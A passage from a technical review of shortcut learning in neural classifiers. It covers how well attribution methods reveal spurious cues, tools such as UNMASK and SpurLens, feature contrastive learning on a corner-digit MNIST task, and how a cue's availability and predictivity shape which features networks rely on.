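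The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the decisive feature appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They also found it with gradients of the loss, the quantity that contextual utility uses. The gradients of networks trained to resist deliberate attacks highlighted only the block with the digit.

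The corner-digit task could produce similar leakage. A gradient map might highlight the corner beside a 7 because filled corners matter beside a 3, even if the network labels the 7 correctly with or without the small digit. Erasing the small digit would show whether the label depends on it. The gradient and the erasure test can also disagree without leakage, because a derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel, whereas erasing a digit changes many pixels by a large amount.

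### Explanation methods and unknown cues

Gradient maps are the simplest kind of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the prediction. Developers use attribution to look for cues they did not suspect. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues themselves to test whether this works.

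They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had not put in the chosen class, then counted how many moved into that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

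They then compared attribution maps by visual similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. An ideal map for the spurious network would mark only the tag.

| Attribution method | Spurious network's map compared with the ideal map | Normal network's map compared with the same ideal map | Maps of the two networks on images without the tag |
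|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The methods highlight the tag whether or not a network relies on it. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient map matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the spurious network's (0.71). None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blur.

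The last column represents a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer to the problem. The numbers support this conclusion less strongly for three of the methods, whose maps were only weakly similar. But the developer could not tell from a difference between two maps that a tag is responsible, and usually has no normal network for comparison.

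Their study of 200 people is more direct evidence. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, most of them with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, the median rating for spurious models was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, so no group clearly rejected these models. After a warning, only participants using TCAV rejected them, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag".

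A newer test separates what a network learned from what is conspicuous in an image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first setting, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks from the first setting did use the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

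All five attribution methods gave watermarked pixels about twice the average importance in every setting, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance scores. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two settings, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps. A bright corner digit on a black background is also conspicuous, so these methods could highlight it whether or not the network uses it.

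Methods that start from a named concept have done better in recent tests. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added an artificial microscope-lens border to pictures of skin lesions at controlled rates to make networks rely on it to different degrees. The border's importance score rose with the network's reliance, and scores stayed near zero for concepts the network had not learned. *Hide and Seek* (2026) similarly trains 11 classifiers with a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's training images, then compares attribution scores with the block's measured effect on accuracy. Graded tests like these are more demanding than judging whether one map looks plausible, but the tester still has to know which cue to study.

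Other methods use more than one image to search for unknown cues. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups the attribution maps of many images to reveal the model's different strategies. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that this method struggles with complex features and severe imbalance, which is a serious drawback when the decisive images are rare. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to regions of particular training images and report finding patch shortcuts that conventional attribution missed.

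Even an accurate map doesn't show whether the network should use the feature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses chest X-ray networks whose maps highlighted the letters marking left and right, a spurious feature, in the same way as signs of disease. A highlighted corner digit is ambiguous in the same way, because the network should use it beside a 3 but not beside a 7.

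### Current tools for text and photographs

Two recent tools look for cues automatically, one by editing examples and the other by comparing existing images. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK to find and remove surface patterns in MNLI. Its language model proposed 625 patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the system tested the remaining 172 for correlation with a label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept ten.

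Before editing any examples, UNMASK checks whether the classifier predicts a pattern's usual label unusually often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. A second language model checks that each edit preserves the correct label. UNMASK counts the pattern as exploited only if the classifier's probability for the usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average after the edits and the fall is statistically significant.

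Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "implies" by 15.0 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. The pattern with the strongest correlation, a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second, failed the test on both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it.

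But the average fall for that pattern was 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed, so it probably failed because the fall wasn't statistically significant. The pattern occurs in only 1% of the examples with its label, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect, which is a general risk with rare cues.

The edits are also imperfect, and in an audit of 100, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occur in one example, UNMASK removes them together, so the measured change can overstate the effect of each. UNMASK passed a useful control on film reviews, where words such as "excellent" correlate with the label because they express it. It tested 13 such patterns in two datasets and counted none as exploited.

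*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers use GPT-4 to list things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs of hydrants by how clearly they show a road. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and ask the model being tested, in three different wordings, whether it sees a hydrant. The gap for that cue is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two ends. They repeat the procedure with photographs that contain no hydrant, where "yes" is a hallucination.

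For each object, they keep the cue with the largest gap, then average over objects. On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, recognised 88.0% of objects with the cue present and 67.6% with it absent. Its hallucination rate was 11.2% with the cue and 1.4% without it. The newest model they tested, Qwen3.5 from February 2026, recognised 96.9% of objects with the cue and 86.4% without it, and its hallucination rates were 6.8% and 0.3%.

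These gaps do not isolate the effect of the cue, because a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden. Ravuru and Srivastava make this objection to SpurLens, which they say measures correlation and not a causal effect. Choosing the largest of many gaps also tends to exaggerate the result, although Hosseini and colleagues found larger gaps than a random baseline would explain. Human reviewers agreed with the detector on 93% of sampled COCO images.

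Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the parts of the model's input that represented the object. Qwen2-VL, an earlier model, then reported seeing the missing object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. On ordinary photographs that lacked the object, the rates were 13.5% with the cue and 1.8% without it. The researchers suggest that the models handled the altered inputs badly because those inputs were unlike normal images. Erasing a corner digit from an image of a 9 has the same problem.

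SpurLens also needs enough photographs of each cue. If only 20 photographs in a collection show the cue, at least 30 of the 50 top-ranked photographs will lack it, and the gap will understate how much the model relies on the cue.

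## Feature contrastive learning and what the corner-digit experiment found

Kim and colleagues defined contextual utility and sensitivity as parts of a training method, feature contrastive learning (FCL), which trains the network to respond more to pixels with high contextual utility and less to the others. They built the corner-digit task to test FCL, but the results also show how well ordinary training works when a cue is rarely informative.

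### How robustness training causes under-reliance

A common way to make a classifier robust is to alter training images slightly and keep their labels. For each image, adversarial training searches within a size limit for the change that most increases the loss, then trains the network to give the original label. This assumes that no change within the limit alters the correct label.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail on MNIST. They wrote a program that tried to turn one digit into another by changing as few pixels as possible, and asked 40 people to label the results. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. On images where people saw a new digit, an ordinary network gave the same label as they did 80% of the time. Five networks designed to resist small changes did so 27% to 58% of the time. Among adversarially trained networks, the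 rate of matching labels fell as the size limit rose.

No single limit avoids the problem, because shifting a 3 slightly to one side can alter more pixels than turning it into a 5. A limit high enough to cover the shift also trains the network to ignore the change to a 5, while a lower limit leaves it sensitive to the shift. The resistant networks still labelled about 99% of unaltered images correctly, because MNIST contains other regularities that survive small changes, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8.

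Rauter, Nocker and colleagues later found the same trade-off in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They tested a small network on the digits that Tramèr's team had altered by hand. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) extended the test to CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house-number images. They used an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change its class. Ordinary networks usually gave the new label, but adversarially trained networks often kept the old one. The CIFAR-10 evidence is more reliable because the generator sometimes failed on house numbers.

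Kim and colleagues started from the trade-off. They wanted a network that tolerates random noise and ordinary image damage but still responds to small changes that matter. They did not try to defend against attacks.

### Choosing pixels by their utility

At each training step, FCL calculates the contextual utility of every pixel, meaning how much the loss changes with that pixel, and makes two noisy copies of the image:

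```
for each batch of images:
    for each image x with label y:
        u       = utility of every pixel in x
        low     = the k pixels with the smallest u
        high    = the k pixels with the largest u
        z       = representation of x
        z_plus  = representation of x with noise added to low
        z_minus = representation of x with noise added to high
    total loss = cross-entropy + λ × feature contrastive loss
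    update the network's weights
```

The contrastive loss pulls z_plus towards z and pushes z_minus away from it. Earlier contrastive methods for robustness only pulled altered copies of an image towards the original.

In the corner-digit task, *k* was 256, so about a third of an image's 784 pixels received noise in one copy and another third in the other. The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, where pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For text, the method removes words instead of adding noise.

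If the network has begun to use the corner digit correctly, the corner pixels should be among the 256 with the highest utility in an image of class 13, and the loss makes the representation more sensitive to them. When the corner digit appears beside a 7, its pixels should be among those with the lowest utility, so the loss makes the representation less sensitive to them.

The method works only if the network has begun to learn the cue. If the network does not yet respond to the corner beside a 3, the corner pixels in that image have almost no utility and may fall in the lowest group. FCL would then train the network to ignore the pixels it needs. Kim and colleagues found that utilities fluctuate early in training, so they start with cross-entropy alone and add the FCL loss later. They also suggest taking the utilities from another model, such as one trained on more data, which could help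 with cues the network has missed.

FCL also doesn't check whether the noise changes the correct label. In an image of a 7, for example, the highest-utility pixels probably include the strokes. A person would often still read the noisy copy as a 7, but the loss pushes its representation away from the original's. The method therefore makes the classifier more sensitive to changes in useful pixels generally, including changes that a good classifier should tolerate.

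### The contrastive loss

For one image, the loss is

ℓ_FCL = −log [A / (A + B + C)], where

A = e^(sim(z, z⁺)/τ)

B = e^(sim(z, z⁻)/τ)

C = Σ e^(sim(z, z_j)/τ), summed over the other images *j* in the batch.

Here z is the network's next-to-last-layer representation of the original image, z⁺ is that of the copy with noise in low-utility pixels, z⁻ is that of the copy with noise in high-utility pixels, and z_j is that of another image in the batch. Cosine similarity, written sim, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, so a network cannot lower the loss just by scaling up all its representations.

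The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose z⁺ has a similarity of 0.95 to z, z⁻ has a similarity of 0.90, and the only other image in the batch has a similarity of 0.20. With τ = 0.1, the value used for the corner-digit task, the loss is 0.47. If training lowers z⁻'s similarity from 0.90 to 0.50, the loss falls to 0.01. With τ = 2, the value used for CIFAR-10, the same change lowers the loss only from 0.98 to 0.91.

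The sum C includes other images of the same class, so the loss pushes two 3s apart as well as a 3 and an 8. This works against the classification loss, which is easier to reduce when images of one class have similar representations. The weight λ limits the conflict. It was 0.001 in the corner-digit task, so a contrastive loss of 0.47 adds less than 0.0005 to the total loss.

Kim and colleagues also tried an older contrastive loss:

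ℓ_margin = dist(z, z⁺)² + max(0, γ − dist(z, z⁻))².

The first term grows with the distance between the original and the low-utility copy. The second adds a penalty only when the high-utility copy is closer to the original than the margin γ. This loss doesn't use the other images in the batch, but it gave similar results on the corner-digit task, so comparing different images was probably not essential there.

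### The corner-digit results

Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, which scans an image with the same small filters at every position, for 20 passes through the data. For FCL, they used cross-entropy alone for the first two passes and phased in the contrastive loss over the next two. They ran each method ten times.

They tested the networks on the clean balanced test set and on two noisy versions of it, each with 15% of the pixels (about 118 per image) replaced by random shades of grey. For uniform noise, every pixel was equally likely to be replaced. For non-uniform noise, the probability was inversely proportional to the pixel's standard deviation across the training images, so most of the noise fell on pixels that rarely vary.

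In the table, the figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, with a standard error calculated from those deviations.

| Balanced test set | Cross-entropy | FCL | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5% ± 0.9 | 92.1% ± 1.3 | −0.4 (0.5) |
| Uniform noise | 41.2% ± 11.8 | 63.8% ± 5.3 | +22.6 (4.1) |
| Non-uniform noise | 54.7% ± 7.0 | 69.0% ± 3.5 | +14.2 (2.5) |

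On clean images, the difference in accuracy was smaller than its standard error, so there was no sign that FCL helped. On noisy images, FCL raised accuracy by more than five standard errors in both cases. FCL's results also varied less between runs.

### Ordinary training had already learned the cue

A network that ignores the corners cannot score above 66.7% on the balanced test, so an average of 92.5% means that the ordinary networks used them. The score also sets a minimum for the rare classes. Let *C* be the average accuracy on the ten common classes and *R* the average on the five rare ones. Then

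92.5% = (10*C* + 5*R*)/15, so *R* = 277.5% − 2*C*.

Since *C* cannot exceed 100%, *R* is at least 77.5%. If the networks made some mistakes on the common classes, *R* was higher, for example 81.5% if *C* was 98%, or 87.5% if *C* was 95%.

The same reasoning applies to all images with a central 0 to 4, half of which have a corner digit in the balanced test. Even if the networks made no mistakes on classes 5 to 9, they labelled at least 88.75% of these images correctly. A network that ignored the corners would label at most 50% of them correctly.

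About 50 training images per rare class were thus enough for ordinary cross-entropy training to learn most of the rule, although the corner digit was irrelevant in nearly all its other appearances. This result is useful because the task's design might suggest that such training would fail.

It also limits what the experiment can show about sensitivity. For FCL, the minimum accuracy on the rare classes is 76.2%. FCL may have improved on the rare classes and lost half as many points on the common ones, but the published averages would not show this because the gains and losses would cancel out. The clean results fit Kim and colleagues' description of FCL as maintaining sensitivity while improving robustness, but they give no evidence that FCL teaches a network to use a cue that ordinary training misses. A harder version of the task, with perhaps five images per rare class, would test that better.

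### What the noisy images leave undecided

The large gains under noise could have several causes. Noise adds bright pixels to the corners, which a network may mistake for a small digit. If each corner region measured 7 by 7 pixels, uniform noise would put about seven random grey pixels in it, which could be enough to make a network label a plain 3 as 13.

Class frequencies could cause the opposite error. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied what networks predict as inputs become less like the training data. On rotated or noisy images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, average predictions moved towards a fixed output close to the class proportions in training. They traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar images produced weaker signals, so the network's constant terms determined more of the output. The pattern was common across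 eight datasets but had exceptions, including adversarial images.

Each rare class makes up about 0.1% of the corner-digit training set, so a network that falls back on the class proportions will almost never predict one. Noise could therefore lower accuracy on classes 10 to 14 even if the network still partly detects the corner digit. Applying logit adjustment to both methods' predictions would help show how much of FCL's advantage comes from a weaker bias towards the common classes.

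The different kinds of error would be visible in a confusion matrix:

| Effect of the noise | Typical error | Classes most affected |
|---|---|---|
| The network mistakes noise for a corner digit | 3 labelled as 13 | 0 to 4 |
| The network loses the corner digit, or falls back on class frequencies | 13 labelled as 3 | 10 to 14 |
| The network takes bright corners as evidence for a central 5 to 9 | 3 or 13 labelled as 8 | 0 to 4 and 10 to 14 |
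| The network misreads the central digit | 7 labelled as 9 | All |

Without per-class figures, the averages don't show how much the networks relied on the corners. FCL's 63.8% under uniform noise is below the 66.7% ceiling for a network that ignores the corners. A network could score 63.8% by reading 96% of the central digits correctly and ignoring the corners. Under non-uniform noise, FCL's 69.0% is slightly above the ceiling, so at least some of the networks still used the corners, but accuracy on the rare classes could have been anything from 7% to 100%.

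FCL networks also had more exposure to noise. FCL computes representations of two noisy copies of each image and trains the network to keep one of these representations close to the original's. Kim and colleagues write that the models see no noisy images in training, but this is true only of the images used for the classification loss. A fair control would add noise to ordinary training too. They included such controls in their experiments on photographs, but not in the corner-digit task.

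Their explanation is that FCL learns which pixels are less informative in a given context and relies on them less. If so, one might expect FCL to help most when the noise falls mainly on uninformative pixels, but it helped more against uniform noise. Uniform noise lowered accuracy by 51.3 percentage points for the ordinary networks and 28.2 for the FCL networks, a 45% smaller loss. Non-uniform noise lowered it by 37.8 and 23.1 points, a 39% smaller loss. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a pixel that seldom varies can still be informative, as a corner pixel beside a 3 may be.

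### Word sensitivity in film reviews

A test on text measured sensitivity more directly. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains sentences from film reviews, with human ratings of sentiment for whole sentences and single words. Kim and colleagues trained small language models to label sentences as positive or negative, without access to the word ratings. They then compared each model's sensitivity to a word with how strong human raters judged the word's sentiment to be.

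The correlation between sensitivity and sentiment strength was 0.67 with ordinary training and 0.76 with FCL. In the sentence "A well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", the ordinary model was most sensitive to "friendship" and not at all to "well-made". The FCL model was most sensitive to "lovely" and "well-made", and barely responded to "friendship".

Both models labelled 87.5% of the test sentences correctly, so the change in sensitivity did not improve classification. The correlation also does not show that FCL handles context better. Kim and colleagues left out words with nearly neutral ratings, and a word like "not" can carry little sentiment itself but reverse the meaning of the words around it. The test may therefore have excluded the words that most resemble the corner digit.

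### Corrupted photographs

The remaining experiments tested robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, Kim and colleagues replaced pixels with random values, as in the corner-digit task. They also used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are standard sets of images corrupted in 19 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.

One of their comparison methods was Patch Gaussian, from *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019). It adds noise to a randomly placed square in each training image and keeps the label. Adding noise to the whole image had made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, and blanking out a square had done the reverse. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian improved both robustness and clean accuracy. For one network, accuracy on clean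 images rose from 96.2% to 96.6%, and errors on corrupted images fell by about 20% relative to ordinary training.

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Added noise" means ordinary training with an extra classification loss on copies with noise in every pixel.

| Test images | Cross-entropy | Added noise | FCL | Patch Gaussian | Patch Gaussian and FCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 13.2 | 34.1 | 37.5 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
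| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 3.7 | 8.1 | 14.8 | 3.9 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 71.4 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 44.3 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 34.1 | 34.1 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 36.3 |

The first row shows why the corner-digit experiment needed a noise control. Added noise alone raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images by 20.9 points and FCL raised it by 24.3, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors over five runs. On CIFAR-100, added noise alone produced 40% of FCL's gain, so choosing pixels by utility probably contributes to the gain there.

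Patch Gaussian chooses its pixels at random, yet it did far better than FCL on CIFAR-10 and somewhat better on ImageNet-C. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was more than twice FCL's. Adding FCL to Patch Gaussian raised accuracy by another 3.7 points on those images but by almost nothing on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

FCL did clearly better than Patch Gaussian only on CIFAR-100. This comparison may be unfair to Patch Gaussian, because Kim and colleagues tested it there only with noise levels up to 0.1. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues report that levels up to 1.0 generally worked best, though they tested on CIFAR-10, not CIFAR-100.

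FCL's gains on CIFAR-10-C also came almost entirely from noisy images. It raised accuracy on these from 49.7% to 64.2%, but changed average accuracy for blur, weather and digital damage by about half a percentage point or less. FCL therefore helped most when the test images resembled the noisy copies it used in training. None of the 19 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C is meant to change the correct label, so these tests cannot reveal under-reliance.

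### Later work on both errors

No one appears to have published a replication of the corner-digit experiment or used its task in a later paper. The results therefore rest on ten runs per method with one small network. Later studies of training against both errors have used other data.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, 2022), which shares an author with the FCL paper, added contrastive terms to adversarial training on MNIST. The networks were tested on digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues' program, which is meant to change the label. Adversarial training alone gave 85.7% accuracy on these digits. Adding a term for ordinary attacks lowered this to 82.5%, and adding a further term for the label-changing images raised it to 87.8%. Accuracy under ordinary attacks stayed close to 99% in all three cases.

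The meaning of the 87.8% is unclear. The program often fails to produce an image that people read as a new digit, and Ovalle and colleagues do not say whether they scored the networks against the original labels or new ones. Their formula also pulls these images towards the originals, which would be wrong for an image whose label has really changed.

In language processing, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) also uses contrastive learning to counter both errors. It calls an altered text "fickle" if the model wrongly changes its prediction and "obstinate" if the model wrongly keeps it.

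Rauter and colleagues got the new labels more directly, by asking people. Ten people labelled 500 altered digits, and the researchers trained a network on these together with ordinary adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 79.0% under attack and 71.0% on the hand-altered digits, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% after adversarial training alone. Training on the two kinds of image one after the other gave 52.1% under attack and 67.0% on the hand-altered digits. Even the network trained on both kinds at once was less accurate on the hand-altered digits than an ordinary network, which reached 80.0%.

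## What makes a cue easy or hard to learn

With ordinary training, the classifier learned most of the corner-digit rule from about 250 decisive images. Another cue that is just as rare might need more, because networks learn some cues much more easily than others.

*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) compared two cues, each made of 27 pixels, in images of 30 by 30 pixels. One cue was a scatter of pixels that was even in the first class, denser in the centre in the second and denser in the corners in the third. The other was a group of three small symbols at random positions, whose mix of plus signs and crosses indicated the class. Either cue was enough to classify an image. On average, the networks needed 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter alone and 849 to learn the symbols alone.

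When every training image contained both cues, a network with 100 hidden units correctly classified 96.2% of test images that had only the scatter and 33.3% of those that had only the symbols, which is chance for three classes. When the researchers made the scatter indicate the wrong class in 23% of the training images, the network learned both cues and scored 85.0% on the symbols alone and 77.4% on the scatter alone.

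Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties that affect which cue a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The scatter and the symbols had almost the same predictivity, but the scatter was far more available.

### Two hidden features with known strengths

To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. The label y is −1 or +1, and the two labels are equally common. Each feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yμ, so its values tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Within a class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments. The predictivity ρ of a feature is the probability that its sign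 matches the label:

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)) = ½ [1 + erf(μ/√2)], or equivalently μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1).

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network never receives the two numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity. The researchers could also make a feature less available by passing it through a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input, which they call nesting.

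After training, they tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, many of which pair a positive value of one with a negative value of the other. With the network's predictions ŷ coded as 0 or 1, and n the number of test points, the reliance score is

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ).

The reliance score is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance score minus the optimal classifier's. For these data, the optimal classifier separates the classes with a straight boundary.

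The subtraction matters because the optimal classifier also uses the shortcut a little. If the predictivities are 0.90 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight. It is correct 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, and its reliance score is about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would therefore have a shortcut bias of 0.67. A network with a positive bias uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still use the core feature more than the shortcut.

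### Availability can outweigh predictivity

Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and trained networks on 3,200 examples, averaging the results over ten runs. Their default network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive.

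The bias grew as the researchers added layers, with the shortcut 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85. In networks with two hidden layers, the bias was larger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones when the shortcut was 32 times as strong and the predictivities were equal. As expected, networks also favoured a shallowly embedded feature over a deeply embedded one of equal strength.

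For an image version, they drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each to represent one feature. The circle was the shortcut and covered one to five times as many pixels as the square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even when its colour predicted the label less well than the square's.

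The researchers found a similar effect in pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. Networks classified birds on the "wrong" background more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took away the background's colour. These changes made the background less available but didn't change its correlation with the label.

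### What the kernel analysis proves

Hermann and colleagues also studied the bias mathematically with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks learn. They measured a network's sensitivity to each feature by how its predictions change when the feature's strength in the input changes. In a linear network, they proved, the sensitivities to the two features are always equal, so availability causes no bias. A network with ReLU units is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

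α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

If two features are equally predictive, the classifier always relies more on whichever is more available. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, the classifier relies more on the shortcut once it is 1.24 times as strong in the input as the core feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.60 has to be about five times as strong.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and unlimited width, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together, which is awkward because either feature alone would predict the label perfectly if the classes didn't overlap. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The result supports the experiments but does not prove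 that every deep nonlinear network must learn shortcuts.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of closely packed examples and found that linear networks can favour shortcuts too. In their analysis the training data form clusters, and a cluster that holds a share π of the data, with its centre at distance m from zero, gets the weight

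w = πm / (V + πm²),

where V is the average variance within the clusters. The formula holds for squared-error loss and clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another. Suppose m is 1 and two clusters contain 47.5% and 2.5% of the data. If V is 0.001, their weights are 0.998 and 0.962, which are almost equal. If V is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.02. This bias comes from the number of examples that share a feature, whereas Hermann and colleagues varied the feature's strength in each example, so the two results are compatible.

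### Colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which features a network represents before training. They made images that combined one of ten shapes with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They passed the images through networks with random weights and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

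The researchers then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was still easier to read from the networks than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. In some layers, the less readable feature of the pair was harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. These results describe what the networks represented, which can differ from what they used to classify the images.

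Another experiment in the same study directly tested which features a network uses. Each input consisted of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract an easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature in the second half required an exclusive-or computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but it already relied more on the easy feature when that one matched the label 80% of the time.

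Whether shape or texture is easier to learn depends on how much of each an image contains. In a 2018 experiment, Geirhos and others gave networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and the networks mostly classified them by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture also filled the background, which made it more available than the shape.

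Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled images, the same architecture kept 62% after a more modern training procedure, and the humans in the study kept 76%. How easily a network can use a feature therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture.

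Networks can also learn coarse patterns instead of fine ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) separates images into low-frequency components (broad variations in brightness) and high-frequency components (fine detail). Networks learned from a few of the broad variations even though the fine detail predicted the label better. They could learn from the fine detail when the broad variations weren't competing with it.

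### The same cue in different networks

How available a cue is depends on both the cue and the network. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task in which networks classify digits as even or odd. In training, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test, the patch's position is random. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so it learns to use the patch's position and does badly on the test. Deep Sets, another architecture, divides the image into pieces, processes each separately and combines the results without regard to position. It cannot tell the two corners apart, so the patch does not mislead it.

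Park and colleagues drew digits with textured strokes and trained two small networks, one convolutional and one that combines image patches through attention, on images in which the texture always matched the digit. On test images where the texture didn't match the digit, the convolutional network named the right digit 3.2% of the time and the attention network 48.0% of the time.

Murali and colleagues estimate how hard a cue is to learn from its prediction depth. They use the representation at each layer to classify an image by its nearest neighbours among the training images, and record the layer after which the predicted class stops changing. A low average depth means that a few layers are enough. In one experiment, they stacked two pictures in each training image, each of which perfectly indicated the class, and treated the top one as spurious and the bottom one as core. The table gives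 ResNet-18's accuracy after they blanked out the top picture. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Spurious picture (average depth) | Core picture (average depth) | Accuracy on the core picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 98.95% |
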